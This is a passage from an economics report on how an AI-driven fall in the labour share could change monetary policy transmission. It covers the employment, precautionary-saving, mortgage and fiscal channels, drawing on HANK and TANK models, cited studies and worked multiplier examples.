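| 1.5 | 1.27 | 2.00 |

More hand-to-mouth households make monetary policy stronger if χ is above 1 and weaker if it is below 1. The formula makes sense only while λχ is less than 1. As λχ approaches 1, the effect grows without limit, which is a reason not to take the larger numbers literally.

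In the formula, hand-to-mouth households receive a fraction λ of existing income and a fraction λχ of any extra income. Monetary policy is stronger than in RANK if the second fraction is larger than the first. Suppose both fractions are 30 per cent, and a fall in the labour share lowers both to 20 per cent. Hand-to-mouth households are then poorer relative to everyone else, but a rate cut has the same effect on output as before.

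Here too, the fraction of the total effect that is indirect is a poor guide to the size of the total. For a brief rate change, this fraction is close to λχ. With χ at 0.5, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it from about 15 to 25 per cent, while the total effect falls from 0.82 to 0.67 times its size in RANK. Bilbiie (2024) makes the general point in a lecture that the indirect fraction rises with λ whatever the value of χ.

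When χ is 1, the share of hand-to-mouth households affects the channels through which monetary policy works but not its total effect on spending. With λ at 0.3, only 70 per cent of spending responds directly to the interest rate. But hand-to-mouth households spend their part of each round of new income, which multiplies the initial effect by 1/0.7 and exactly offsets the smaller direct response. This result is the two-agent version of a benchmark that the economist Iván Werning set out in 2015 for a richer model, in which households face uninsurable risks and borrowing limits.

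Werning's result is useful mainly because it shows the conditions under which inequality matters. As Bilbiie describes it, monetary policy is stronger than in the benchmark if households face more income risk in recessions, or if liquid funds are easier to get in booms. The model of Kaplan and colleagues also departs from the benchmark, because it includes investment and a government whose interest bill changes with the policy rate.

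The main omission in a two-agent model is the risk of future hardship, since its savers never worry about becoming hand-to-mouth. People who fear for their jobs save more, which deepens a recession, and a rate cut that makes jobs safer lets them save less. Bilbiie (2024), in *Monetary Policy and Heterogeneity*, adds this risk and separates it from inequality between the two groups. He reports that in an estimated version of the model, changes in risk amplify business cycles more than changes in inequality do. An extended TANK model can come close to HANK, as Debortoli and Galí found, but the simple two-agent formula could miss an important part of the change in transmission if AI made many jobs less secure.

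### What decides whose income responds

In Bilbiie's model, the sensitivity χ depends on the labour market and on how the government shares out profits:

χ = 1 + φ(1 − τ/λ).

Here φ measures how much wages have to rise to persuade people to work more, and τ is the tax rate on profits, with the revenue going to hand-to-mouth households. After a rate cut, wages rise and profits fall, for the same reason as in the American HANK model. Without the tax, hand-to-mouth households gain from the higher wages and lose nothing from the lower profits, so their income rises by more than output. With the tax, they bear part of the fall in profits. If φ is 1 and λ is 0.3, tax rates of 15, 30 and 45 per cent give χ values of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so changing the tax rate alone can make monetary policy stronger or weaker than in RANK.

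US data also suggest that taxes and benefits can reverse the result. Bilbiie compares the incomes of the top and bottom halves of the population in the recessions of 2008 and 2020. The gap widened before taxes and transfers, consistent with a χ above 1, but narrowed after them because government support rose so much. Both recessions brought unusually large support programmes, and neither began with an ordinary rate increase. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on how incomes respond to monetary policy, but it makes it hard to defend any value of χ chosen without accounting for taxes and transfers.

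### Who gains from a rate change?

The textbook account of profits also has a problem. In that account, when the central bank raises rates, demand falls, and wages fall faster than prices because firms are slow to cut their prices. The markup (the gap between prices and costs) widens, so profits take a larger share of income and labour takes a smaller one. A rate cut does the reverse.

Cantore, Ferroni and León-Ledesma (2020), in *The missing link*, find the opposite in the data. After an unexpected rate increase, the labour share rose in the United States, the euro area, Britain, Canada and Australia, while real wages fell or at least did not rise. Their data run from the mid-1980s to the recession of 2008. Interest rates usually change in response to the economy, so they used several methods to isolate the changes that did not. For the United States, one method used movements in interest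 rate futures around the Federal Reserve's announcements. The result held across these methods and across different definitions of the labour share.

Workers do not gain from the tightening, even though the labour share rises. In a hypothetical case where real wages fall by 0.2 per cent and output per hour falls by 0.5 per cent, the labour share rises by about 0.3 per cent. Cantore and colleagues suggest that productivity falls because firms cut employment by less than output, and that wages fall less than productivity because pay adjusts slowly.

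They then checked whether more elaborate New Keynesian models could reproduce the pattern, including models with fixed production costs, firms that borrow to pay wages, production in which workers and machines complement each other, and wage bargaining. Several matched the response of output and inflation reasonably well but still got the labour share wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone using such models to work out who gains from monetary policy.

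If the pattern also holds for rate cuts, workers receive a smaller share of the extra income than of existing income. Suppose a cut raises output from 100 to 101 and lowers the labour share from 60 to 59.8 per cent. Total wages rise from 60 to about 60.4, so workers receive about 40 per cent of the extra income. Wages rise by about 0.7 per cent, while output rises by 1 per cent. If hand-to-mouth households live on wages and their pay rises at the same rate as other workers' pay, χ is also about 0.7, and with λ at 0.3 the rate cut is about 13 per cent weaker than in RANK.

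Their pay may well not move in line with everyone else's. Market incomes become more unequal during US recessions, which suggests that poorer households lose proportionately more. This can happen even when the labour share rises, because low-paid workers can lose their jobs while most other people keep their pay. To determine χ, a model therefore needs to describe which workers gain or lose work, as well as how income is divided between wages and profits.

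In *Monetary policy transmission, the labour share and HANK models*, Lenney (2022) corrects the textbook model by adding a second kind of labour. Some people make existing goods, while others work to expand the range of goods on sale, as product designers might. The labour share then no longer has to fall one for one as the markup rises, and in Lenney's model it rises after a monetary tightening, as it does in the data.

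The repair changes the role of capital income. In the textbook model, higher profits after a rate increase support shareholders' spending and soften the downturn. In Lenney's model, capital income contributes significantly to the fall in demand in both the RANK and HANK versions. Monetary policy thus affects spending through owners' incomes as well as workers'. This channel could matter more if capital received 60 per cent of income, though how much more would depend on how readily owners adjust their spending.

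Recent studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Milani (2025), in *Inflation, Monetary Policy, and Capital-Labor Inequality*, estimates a New Keynesian model with separate workers and capitalists on more than sixty years of US data, including wages and corporate profits. In these estimates, tighter monetary policy and shocks that let firms raise their markups both increase inequality between capital and labour. A decline in workers' bargaining power accounts for much of the rise in inequality at its peaks.

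Part of the disagreement may come from the period, since Milani's data start decades earlier and include the inflation after the pandemic. Milani's estimates also depend on the structure of a New Keynesian model, a type of model that Cantore and colleagues found unable to match the labour share. Cantore and colleagues measure the share directly and find the same pattern in five economies, so their result is the better guide to which way the share moves after a rate change. But it describes firms that kept many of their staff when demand fell, and a firm that can hand the work to AI may have less reason to keep them.

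## Would rate cuts still work through jobs and wages?

Rate cuts would probably still work through jobs and wages after a large fall in the labour share, but less strongly. In a simple version of the reference case, a cut raises total spending by about 15 per cent less than before. The loss would be larger if firms met extra demand mostly with AI, but could disappear if they mostly hired people. Households would also change their behaviour, and some of those changes would strengthen the employment channel.

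### The multiplier in the reference case

Suppose a rate cut leads households and firms to spend an extra 100 before anyone's income has changed. That money becomes wages and capital income. Assume, for illustration, that workers spend 60% of any extra income and owners of capital spend 5%. The example leaves out taxes and imports.

With a labour share of 60 per cent, workers receive 60 of the extra 100 and spend 36 of it, while owners receive 40 and spend 2. The resulting 38 is income for someone else, who spends 38 per cent of it in turn, and so on. The rounds add up to

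100 / (1 − average MPC) = 100 / (1 − 0.38) = 161.

If the labour share falls to 40 per cent, workers spend 24 of the first 100 and owners spend 3. The average MPC is then 0.27 and total spending is 137. The multiplier (total spending divided by initial spending) falls from 1.61 to 1.37, or by 15 per cent. It falls equally in both versions of the reference case because it depends on how income is divided between workers and owners, not on the amount of income.

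Monetary policy keeps most of its effect here because the first 100 of spending does not depend on the labour share. Workers' spending from their extra pay falls from 58 to 33. The employment channel could therefore lose over 40 per cent of its effect, while rate cuts as a whole lose 15 per cent.

The result is sensitive to the MPCs. If workers spent only 25 pence of each extra pound of income, closer to the 20 pence in the Bank of England's model, the multiplier would fall from 1.20 to 1.15, or by about 5 per cent. The evidence on MPCs comes mostly from one-off payments, but it suits this question fairly well because the income gains from a rate cut are also temporary.

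### Who supplies the extra output?

The calculation assumes that workers and owners split extra income in the same proportions as existing income, but they may not. If wages take a fraction m of extra income, the multiplier with these MPCs is 1 / (0.95 − 0.55m), which depends on m and not directly on the labour share.

| Wages' share of extra income | Before | After | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Change |
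|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the labour share | 60% | 40% | 1.61 | 1.37 | −15% |
| A third below the labour share | 40% | 27% | 1.37 | 1.24 | −9% |
| A third above the labour share | 80% | 53% | 1.96 | 1.52 | −22% |
| Unchanged, because firms still hire people to expand | 60% | 60% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0% |
| Very low, because firms use AI to expand | 60% | 10% | 1.61 | 1.12 | −31% |

The second row matches the earlier example based on Cantore and colleagues' findings, in which workers receive about 40 per cent of the income that a rate cut adds. Because less of that income goes to workers to begin with, a lower labour share weakens the jobs and wages channel by less.

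The last two rows differ only in how firms expand after AI has taken over many tasks. An insurer, for example, might use AI for routine claims and people for disputed ones. When it gains customers, it can process more routine claims without hiring anyone, as long as it can rent more computing power. If computing power is scarce, or if many of the new claims end in disputes, it needs more staff. An economy with a low labour share could therefore have a strong employment channel if firms needed more workers to expand, though this seems less likely the more easily firms can add AI.

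The United States has already gone through a milder change of this kind in the production of investment goods, defined here to include housing and durable consumer goods such as cars. *Structural Changes in Investment and the Waning Power of Monetary Policy* (Bloesch and Weber, 2026) calculates that American workers received 58 cents in pay from each dollar spent on these goods in 1963, but only 46 cents in 2023. Investment reacts strongly to interest rates, so it creates much of the extra labour income that follows a rate cut.

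A third of the households in the model live hand to mouth on their wages. The model's formula implies that an extra dollar of investment raised consumption by about 23 cents using 1963 figures and 18 cents using 2023 figures. If the labour content of all goods fell by another third, as in the reference case, the increase would drop to about 11 cents.

Bloesch and Weber estimate that the same change in real interest rates moves labour income 23 per cent less, and consumption 17 per cent less, in an economy like that of the 2020s than in one like that of the 1960s. Imports account for about half of the weakening. Much of the rest comes from a shift towards software and research, where spending barely reacts to interest rates. The lower labour share by itself reduces the consumption response by only 3 per cent. But in this estimate the labour share falls only in the production of equipment and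 buildings, by about 5 percentage points, and stays the same in consumer goods, so a fall of 20 points across the economy could matter much more.

US data also suggest that consumption and labour income have reacted less to unexpected rate changes since 1983. Bloesch and Weber consider this evidence only suggestive, because few of the unexpected changes in that period were large and their method of identifying such changes may have become less reliable.

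### Which workers gain?

The effect on spending also depends on whose wages rise. Morrison (2025), in *Does Monetary Policy Work through the Labor Market?*, finds that a monetary expansion raises labour income less for workers who do routine tasks than for those who do abstract ones. Routine workers' incomes and assets suggest that they would also spend a larger share of any extra income, so the extra pay goes disproportionately to people who spend less of it. Morrison estimates, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that this weakens the labour market's role in transmission by 22 to 36 per cent.

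An invented example shows how such a loss arises. Suppose routine and abstract workers each earn half of all wages, and their MPCs are 0.6 and 0.3. If everyone's pay rises by 1 per cent, workers spend 45 per cent of the increase. If routine workers' pay rises by 0.4 per cent and abstract workers' pay by 1.6 per cent, the total increase is the same, but workers spend only 36 per cent of it. The effect on spending is a fifth smaller, which is still below Morrison's range of 22 to 36 per cent. A loss in that range therefore requires large differences in pay rises, MPCs or both.

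Morrison attributes the pattern to differences in how easily capital can replace each kind of worker. A rate cut encourages investment, and new equipment raises demand for people who work with it more than for people whose tasks it can do. A HANK model that includes these differences reproduces the pattern qualitatively. In Morrison's thesis, *Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Policy* (2024), matching the model to each group's labour share and to how easily capital can replace that group's labour makes the labour-income channel 25 per cent smaller.

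These percentages apply only to the labour-income channel. If wages account for half of the consumption response, as they do in Kaplan and colleagues' HANK model of the United States, a loss of 22 to 36 per cent in that channel lowers the total response by roughly 11 to 18 per cent.

Other evidence on who gains is mixed, but two studies fit Morrison's result. *Monetary Policy and Inequality under Labor Market Frictions and Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Dolado, Motyovszki and Pappa, 2021) finds that an unexpected easing widens the gap in labour income between high-skilled and less-skilled workers. *Monetary policy, labor income redistribution and the credit channel* (Jasova, Mendicino and colleagues) uses Portuguese administrative records and finds that easier policy raises the pay premium for skill.

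But Patterson (2023), in *The Matching Multiplier and the Amplification of Recessions*, finds in US administrative data that people with high MPCs tend to have earnings that move more with GDP. This makes the economy's overall MPC 20 per cent higher than if everyone's earnings were equally exposed. Both Patterson's and Morrison's results could be right, because Patterson's concerns changes in GDP from any cause, while Morrison's concerns monetary expansions.

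The state of the labour market may matter too. Bergman, Matsa and Weber (2020), in *Heterogeneous Labor Market Effects of Monetary Policy*, compare American cities and find that easing does more for the employment of Black workers, women and people who did not finish high school where the labour market is tighter. Alves, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK*, put estimates of who gains into a HANK model and find that monetary policy becomes stronger or weaker depending on the data used. Economists have not settled the direction of the effect, so Morrison's figures are best read as a sign of how large it could be.

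It is also unclear which workers would be in the position of routine workers in an economy with much more AI. According to Pew figures in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), jobs with high exposure to AI pay $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs. If AI replaces well-paid office workers, the people who miss out on pay rises after a rate cut might have lower MPCs. The dampening that Morrison describes would then shrink or reverse.

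In Rubbo's (2026) *A Theory of Worker Betas*, automating office work weakens monetary policy. Her model has 30 occupations and many kinds of equipment, buildings and intellectual property. Firms cannot add much capital at short notice, so when demand rises they hire more of the workers who can do the same tasks. These workers' incomes are therefore more sensitive to demand, the opposite of Morrison's finding for routine workers. If middle-skill jobs become easier to automate, more of the gain from a rate cut goes to middle earners, who have lower MPCs than the low-paid.

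The disagreement is largely about how fast firms can expand their capital, as it was for the insurer. If firms can add AI quickly, office workers would gain little from a rate cut. A smaller share of the extra income would go to wages overall, but more of that share would go to people with high MPCs. If AI capacity is scarce, a larger share of the extra income would go to wages, but much of it would go to office workers, who spend less of it. Each case has offsetting effects, so knowing which jobs AI can do is not enough to predict how transmission would change.

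### Could more households live from one pay packet to the next?

The analysis so far has assumed that each group's MPC stays the same when the distribution of income changes. Elina and Huleux (2024), in *Labor Income Inequality and the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, find that this simplification can give the wrong answer. They simulate the same rate cut in two versions of a HANK model, which use the US distributions of lasting earnings differences and illiquid wealth in 1989 and 2019. Output responds 12.4 per cent more strongly in the 2019 version, whereas the simple multiplier would predict a weaker response because high earners receive more of the income and spend a smaller share of it.

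The reason is that high earners save more. They value wealth for its own sake, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model of AI, and their extra saving pushes down the interest rate. The lower rate gives poorer households less reason to save, so more of them end up with no liquid savings. In a simpler version of the model with a single asset, the MPC of the bottom nine-tenths of earners rises from 0.38 to 0.41. They also become less willing to shift spending over time when the interest rate changes, and the elasticity measuring this falls from 0.59 to 0.55.

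| Response to a rate cut in the main model | 1989 distribution | 2019 distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Part of consumption response due to the interest rate itself | 36% | 20% |
| Part due to labour income | 28% | 42% |
| Part due to taxes | 33% | 36% |
| Part due to share prices | 3% | 2% |
| Consumption response (1989 = 100) | 100 | 131 |
| Investment response (1989 = 100) | 100 | 95 |

If households had no taste for wealth, each one's consumption would rise in proportion to its lasting income, and Elina and Huleux prove that the distribution of that income would then not affect transmission.

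Their result is a useful warning about the multiplier, but it does not easily carry over to a fall in the labour share. They study inequality among wages, and the groups they compare have fairly similar MPCs. In the single-asset version, the top tenth's share of labour income rises from 28 to 34 per cent, and the two groups' MPCs initially differ by only 0.08. Moving 6 per cent of income between them therefore lowers the average MPC by about half a percentage point, which a small rise in poorer households' MPC can easily outweigh.

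The reference case moves 20 per cent of income between groups whose MPCs differ by 0.55, so the average MPC falls by 11 percentage points. Workers' MPC would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.88 to offset this. If it rose by 8 per cent, as it does for poorer households in the single-asset model, the multiplier would be 1.41 instead of 1.37, still 13 per cent below its level before the shift.

Part of the stronger response also comes from the government, which uses its savings on interest to cut taxes on labour income. As in the American HANK model, the response would probably be smaller if the government used those savings to reduce its debt instead.

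The kind of inequality also matters. In the version of Elina and Huleux's model with a realistic amount of liquid wealth, monetary policy becomes weaker when inequality rises because earnings are more volatile over people's lives, rather than because lasting differences in earnings are larger. AI could plausibly increase both kinds of inequality, by raising the lasting rewards for some skills and making other careers less predictable.

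Having more hand-to-mouth households would strengthen the effect of rate cuts only if those households' incomes rose more than in proportion to output, as in the two-agent model. Someone who has lost a job to AI and lives on a fixed benefit may spend every pound of it, but a rate cut that creates jobs for other people does not raise that benefit. The employment channel could therefore weaken even as the number of poor households grew, if few of them had a realistic chance of work.

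### Fear of losing a job

People with savings can respond to a rate cut even if their pay doesn't change, because the cut makes unemployment less of a threat. Deng (2025), in *Monetary Policy and Labor Market Friction in a HANK Model*, measures this effect in a model where finding a job takes time. A higher real interest rate lowers the present value of the profit a firm expects from a new employee, so firms advertise fewer jobs and people who lose their jobs can expect to search for longer. Households that can afford to save more as a precaution, and this extra saving accounts for 16 per cent of the fall in consumption after a rate increase. A cut should reduce precautionary saving and so raise consumption.

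If AI doubled the strength of this effect and changed nothing else, the total response would be about 16 per cent larger, roughly enough to cancel the 15 per cent loss in the reference case. This comparison is rough because it combines results from two different models. Deng's result also depends on how slowly wages adjust and how the government manages its budget.

Fear of job loss strengthens monetary policy transmission only if that fear changes with the interest rate. An accountant who expects AI to take over her job within five years may save more whatever the central bank does. Her saving weakens demand, but it doesn't make the next rate cut more powerful unless the cut makes her employer more likely to keep her.

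The fear effect could weaken if more households lived from one pay packet to the next, because a household with no savings cannot spend more by reducing its precautionary savings.

### When firms replace workers in recessions

The risk of losing a job to AI could depend heavily on the state of the economy. In her May 2024 speech *Crisis Amplifier?*, Gita Gopinath, then the IMF's first deputy managing director, argued that profitable firms can afford to invest in automation and still keep workers they no longer need much, but that they lay those workers off to cut costs in a downturn. She cited research by Jaimovich and Siu, who found that nearly 90 per cent of automation-related job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s came in the first year of recessions. After the 2008 financial crisis, many firms automated instead of rehiring.

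AI could extend this pattern to skilled office work. Gopinath estimated that 30 per cent of jobs in advanced economies were at risk of replacement, but stressed that this was a risk and not a prediction. Later that year, Fortune's *Recession could create an abrupt shift in AI adoption* (2024) reported her view that firms would not replace workers widely until there was a recession. The strict version of this claim is doubtful, because US employment in high-risk occupations has fallen and the gap with other occupations widened after 2022 without a recession, although AI may not have caused all of the widening.

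Rate increases may set off the same process. *Has Monetary Policy Accelerated Job Polarization?* finds that unexpected tightening reduces routine employment in the United States. There is some evidence that firms made more use of the capital they already had. Cheaper new machines do not seem to explain the job losses, because investment goods became more expensive after these rate increases. A firm that already pays for AI tools could easily make more use of them by giving them tasks it had left to its staff.

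Layoffs of this kind could make rate increases more powerful than rate cuts. Suppose the labour share is already 40 per cent. After a rate increase, firms lay off people they had been keeping on, and wages account for 60 per cent of the lost income. The multiplier is 1.61, as high as it was before AI. After a later cut, firms expand mostly by using more AI, and wages make up only 10 per cent of the extra income, so the multiplier is 1.12. A rate increase would therefore lower spending by about 44 per cent more than an equal cut would raise it.

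Timing would also matter more, because a cut early enough to prevent layoffs could save jobs that a later cut would not bring back. Cheaper capital might even encourage more automation during the recovery, as in the model in *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2021).

Some models with automation predict that employment recovers by itself, and even rises above its original level while output is still low. Ferlaino (2026), in *The Dampened Automation Buffer*, argues that this rebound is largely an artefact of assuming a single household that both works and owns all the shares. When profits fall, that household becomes poorer and wants to work more. Workers who own no shares have no such reason, and share ownership would matter even more in an economy where capital receives 60 per cent of income.

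## Would interest payments matter more or less to borrowers?

Interest payments would probably matter more to workers who were already in debt when their pay fell. A rate cut would save them a larger share of their income, and they would have less to fall back on. The effect on total spending would grow by less, because the cut would save them the same amount of money as before. That effect could later shrink if lenders offered smaller loans to people with lower pay. Governments also borrow, and lower wages would reduce their tax revenue.

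### How a rate cut reaches borrowers

The interest on a floating-rate mortgage (adjustable-rate in the US) follows short-term rates. A fixed rate changes only when the fixed period ends or the borrower refinances, taking out a cheaper loan to pay off the old one. Americans can usually refinance without a penalty, so a rate cut can lower their payments, while a rate rise doesn't change payments on existing fixed-rate loans.

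Refinancing has costs, however, and a lender has to agree to it. Di Maggio, Kermani and colleagues (2017), in *Interest Rate Pass-Through*, cite an estimate that refinancing an American mortgage of $100,000 to $200,000 is worthwhile only if the new rate is at least 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points lower. After the 2008 crisis many homeowners could not refinance at all, because their homes had lost value or their credit records had worsened. Someone who had lost a job to AI could also be unable to refinance, so the fixed-rate borrowers who most need lower payments may be the least able to get them.

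The effect on total spending also depends on how savers react. Suppose a rate cut saves borrowers 2,400 a year and costs savers the same amount. If borrowers spend half of their gain and savers, like the owners of capital in the earlier example, cut their spending by 5 per cent of their loss, total spending rises by 1,200 − 120 = 1,080. If the savers are pensioners who live partly on interest and cut their spending by 25 per cent of their loss, it rises by only 600. AI could therefore strengthen this channel a little by concentrating savings among rich people, who barely change their spending when they lose some interest income.

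The calculation assumes that banks pass the cut on to borrowers as fully as to savers. *Rigid Mortgage Rates and Monetary Policy Transmission* describes how this failed to happen in China, where the gap between mortgage rates and the returns on popular savings products widened from 0.75 percentage points in 2019–2020 to 1.9 points in early 2023. Many households used their savings to pay off their mortgages early and consumed less, so rate cuts lowered spending instead of raising it.

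### What borrowers do with the money

Some of the clearest evidence comes from American mortgages on which payments fell automatically. Di Maggio and colleagues follow people who took out loans between 2005 and 2007 with the interest rate fixed for the first five years. The rates reset between 2010 and 2012, when short-term rates were very low, and monthly payments fell by about $940 on average, or 53 per cent. Borrowers did not have to apply or qualify for the reduction, so it did not depend on their finances. They compare the same people before and after the reset, and check the results against borrowers whose rates stayed fixed for ten years.

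Car purchases rose by about $108 a month, or 35 per cent. Borrowers spent about 8 per cent of the extra money on cars in the first year and 14 per cent in the second, and used about another 8 per cent to pay off the mortgage faster. In a second group, with more typical loans, payments fell by only about $280 a month, but borrowers spent a larger share of the gain on cars, 12 and then 18 per cent. Borrowers with little housing wealth responded almost twice as strongly as others.

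These figures leave out most other spending, so the full MPC must be higher. But the fall in interest rates was much larger and longer-lasting than an ordinary cut, and people tend to spend more of a gain they expect to last. Di Maggio and colleagues also could not observe how lenders and bond investors reacted to losing that interest.

Swedish data provide a broader measure of spending. In *Household Debt and Monetary Policy*, Flodén, Kilström and colleagues (2021) use administrative data on households' finances and find that when the policy rate rises by one percentage point, households with debt cut their spending by 0.23 to 0.55 percentage points more than households without debt. In an earlier version, Flodén, Kilström and colleagues (2020) explain that they calculate each household's spending from its tax records, as income plus capital gains minus the change in wealth.

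The average household in Flodén and colleagues' data owes about one year's disposable income, so a one-point rise in its interest rate costs it about 1 per cent of that income. Its spending response implies a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of about 0.5. Households with all or most of their loans at fixed rates did not respond to the policy rate, which suggests that interest payments matter, not just debt. Many of the more indebted homeowners also had little savings to draw on. Those with high debts relative to income had liquid assets worth less than three months' income, compared with eight months for the average homeowner. The result may not hold everywhere, since a study of Italy that Flodén and colleagues cite found only a very weak response.

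Cloyne, Ferreira Mayorga and Surico (2020), in *Monetary Policy when Households have Debt*, use American and British household surveys to compare people with mortgages, renters and people who own their homes outright. People with mortgages drive the response of total consumption to interest rates. Renters react less, and outright owners do not react. But a rate cut raises income in all three groups, and Cloyne and colleagues argue that this increase matters more than the saving on interest.

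If they are right, much of mortgage holders' response to a rate cut comes through the employment channel. If rate cuts created fewer jobs and smaller pay rises in an economy with more AI, mortgage holders would raise their spending by less, even if their interest payments fell by as much as they do now.

### Why the channel is small in the Bank of England's model

Borrowers in UK-HANK pay the policy rate plus a fixed margin, so a rate change reaches them without the delays of a fixed-rate loan. Interest payments still explain little of the effect on GDP. Albuquerque and colleagues say this is because interest is a modest share of total income and the effects on borrowers and savers largely offset each other.

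The Swedish evidence suggests the model could understate the channel. Indebted Swedes change their spending by about half the change in their interest costs, while the average household in UK-HANK spends about a fifth of a windfall within a year. The comparison is loose, because the British figure includes people without debts and measures the response to a one-off payment.

Albuquerque and colleagues also test how much household finances matter by simulating the same one-point rate rise in two versions of the British economy, one based on 1993 to 2007 and the other on 2016 to 2019. In the later version, households have more liquid savings (after subtracting debts) and more housing wealth relative to their pay. The central bank has also created more reserves, and the country has borrowed less from abroad. Over three years, the rate rise has a 25 per cent smaller effect on inflation in the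 later version than in the earlier one, but a 2 per cent larger effect on GDP.

Part of the reason is that people with savings have less need to work more when rates rise. In the earlier version, households with smaller savings offer to work longer hours, which holds down wages and therefore prices. In the later version, rents also rise more and the pound strengthens less. The effect on GDP changes only slightly because larger changes offset one another. Inflation falls by less, so the real interest rate rises by less and people postpone less of their spending. But bank profits fall further, which reduces households' financial income.

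This experiment does not show that monetary policy would regain its influence over inflation if AI left workers with less savings. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the long-run real interest rate and how much government debt foreigners own, and Albuquerque and colleagues do not separate the effects. The mechanism also depends on people finding the extra hours of work they want, which would be harder if firms could use AI instead.

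### A mortgage after pay has fallen

Suppose a household earns 60,000 a year and owes 240,000 at a floating rate of 5 per cent. It pays 12,000 a year in interest, or 20 per cent of its income, ignoring tax and principal repayments. The table shows how this household fares in different versions of the reference case, with new loans limited to 4.5 times income, as in UK-HANK.

| Case | Pay | Interest as a share of pay | Value of a one-point cut as a share of pay | Limit on a new loan |
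|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60,000 | 20% | 4% | 270,000 |
| Everyone's pay falls by a third | 40,000 | 30% | 6% | 180,000 |
| One household in three loses all its pay: the other two | 60,000 | 20% | 4% | 270,000 |
| One household in three loses all its pay: the third | 0 | No pay to cover it | No pay to compare | 0 |
| Output is 50 per cent higher and pay is unchanged | 60,000 | 20% | 4% | 270,000 |

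A household that earns 60,000 and owes 240,000 at a variable rate of 5 per cent pays 12,000 a year in interest. A one-point rate cut saves it 2,400, or 4 per cent of its income. If everyone's pay falls by a third, the same saving is 6 per cent of its income. If the household spends everything it has left after interest, the cut raises its spending by 8.6 per cent (from 28,000), compared with 5 per cent before the fall in pay (from 48,000). But the cut adds 2,400 to demand in both cases.

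The effect on total spending therefore grows only if people spend more of the saving once their pay has fallen. This is plausible, because borrowers with low incomes and little wealth responded strongly in the American study. If the MPC rose from the Swedish estimate of 0.5 to 0.75, the extra spending would rise from 1,200 to 1,800. Even if the household spent the whole saving, the extra spending would be only 2,400, double the original amount.

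The household's debt of 240,000 is now 60,000 above the limit for a new loan. In UK-HANK the limit applies only when people move home or switch between renting and owning, so the household does not have to repay the difference at once. But it cannot borrow more when rates fall, which removes another way for a rate cut to raise its spending.

In time, people repay their old loans and others take out new ones based on lower pay. A household that earns 40,000 and owes 160,000 pays 20 per cent of its income in interest, as the original household did, but a one-point cut saves it only 1,600. So the debt-service channel could strengthen for some years after wages fall, then become weaker than it was before.

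Total wages also fall by a third if one household in three loses all its earnings. Nothing changes for the other two. The household without earnings saves 2,400 from a rate cut but still owes 9,600 in interest, which it can pay only from savings, benefits or help from others. Lower payments do prevent some defaults. Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that, among the more typical American loans, cutting payments by about 20 per cent, the same proportion as here, lowers the likelihood of default over two years by about 40 per cent. But most of those borrowers presumably still had some income, and a slightly smaller bill is of limited use to a household with none.

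The ratio of household debt to total wages is the same whether every household loses a third of its pay or a third of households lose all of theirs. *The Role of Households' Borrowing Constraints in the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, which uses data on all UK mortgages, finds that monetary policy affects consumption most when many households are close to their borrowing limit. It finds no evidence that average debt relative to income matters. An even fall in pay might therefore strengthen the effect of interest rates more than a loss that falls on one household, because the even fall pushes all three households in the example over the limit.

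By contrast, Zurita's *Does household debt affect the transmission mechanism of monetary policy?* finds that in Australia, Sweden, Norway and the world's seven largest economies, rate cuts generally have stronger short-term effects on output when household debt is high. Both findings could be right if more households are near their limits when debts are high, which data on whole economies would not show.

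If output grows by 50 per cent while pay and debts stay the same, the household's position does not change, but a rate cut that used to save borrowers 1 per cent of national income now saves them 0.67 per cent. The debt-service channel therefore loses a third of its strength relative to the size of the economy.

### Where the owners' savings go

Debts could well grow, because owners of capital would have more income and would save much of it, often by lending. *Indebted Demand* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2021) models how this can support spending for a while and then depress it. In the model, rich people save a larger share of a lasting rise in income than everyone else does. As inequality rises, the rich have more to lend, interest rates fall, and other people borrow and spend more. Later, the borrowers' payments move income to the rich, who spend less of it, so demand falls.

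There is some evidence that the rich finance other people's borrowing in this way. Mian and colleagues report that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households financed 30 per cent of the rise in the bottom 90 per cent's net debt between 1982 and 2007.

Rate cuts can also reduce spending later. Suppose a household responds to a cut by borrowing 10,000 from a rich saver at 5 per cent and spending it. Spending rises by 10,000 that year. Afterwards the household pays 500 a year in interest and spends 500 less on other things. If the saver spends 60 per cent of this new income, total spending is 200 a year lower for as long as the loan lasts. One such loan makes little difference, but further cuts lead to more loans, and the central bank then needs lower rates just to keep demand where it was, which leaves it less room to cut.

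The argument depends on how much of their lasting income people spend, which the usual MPC estimates cannot show because they come from one-off payments. If the rich eventually spent all the interest they received, the payments would not reduce demand. Mian and colleagues also discuss an earlier model by Kumhof, Rancière and Winant, in which savers save less of their financial income than borrowers do, and more debt raises demand.

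It is also unclear how much more workers could borrow after a large fall in their pay. In Mian and colleagues' model, the borrowing limit depends on the value of the land, houses and businesses that people can pledge, and lower interest rates raise that value. British lenders also consider income. In the mortgage example, cutting everyone's pay by a third reduces the largest loan they can get by a third, however much their houses are worth. Owners would then have to lend more of their savings to others, such as governments or firms building AI.

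### The government as a borrower

Governments might need those loans, because most of them tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the maximum revenue from labour taxes, as a share of output, approaches zero as the capital share approaches 100 per cent, because a tax on wages cannot raise more than the wages themselves.

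The loss is smaller in the reference case because the government also taxes capital income. Suppose it taxes wages at 35 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, and has debt of 100, equal to national income before the labour share falls.

| | Before | After, output unchanged | After, output 50 per cent higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 21 | 14 | 21 |
| Tax on capital income | 8 | 12 | 18 |
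| Total revenue | 29 | 26 | 39 |
| Revenue as a share of national income | 29% | 26% | 26% |
| Cost of a one-point higher interest rate, as a share of revenue | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

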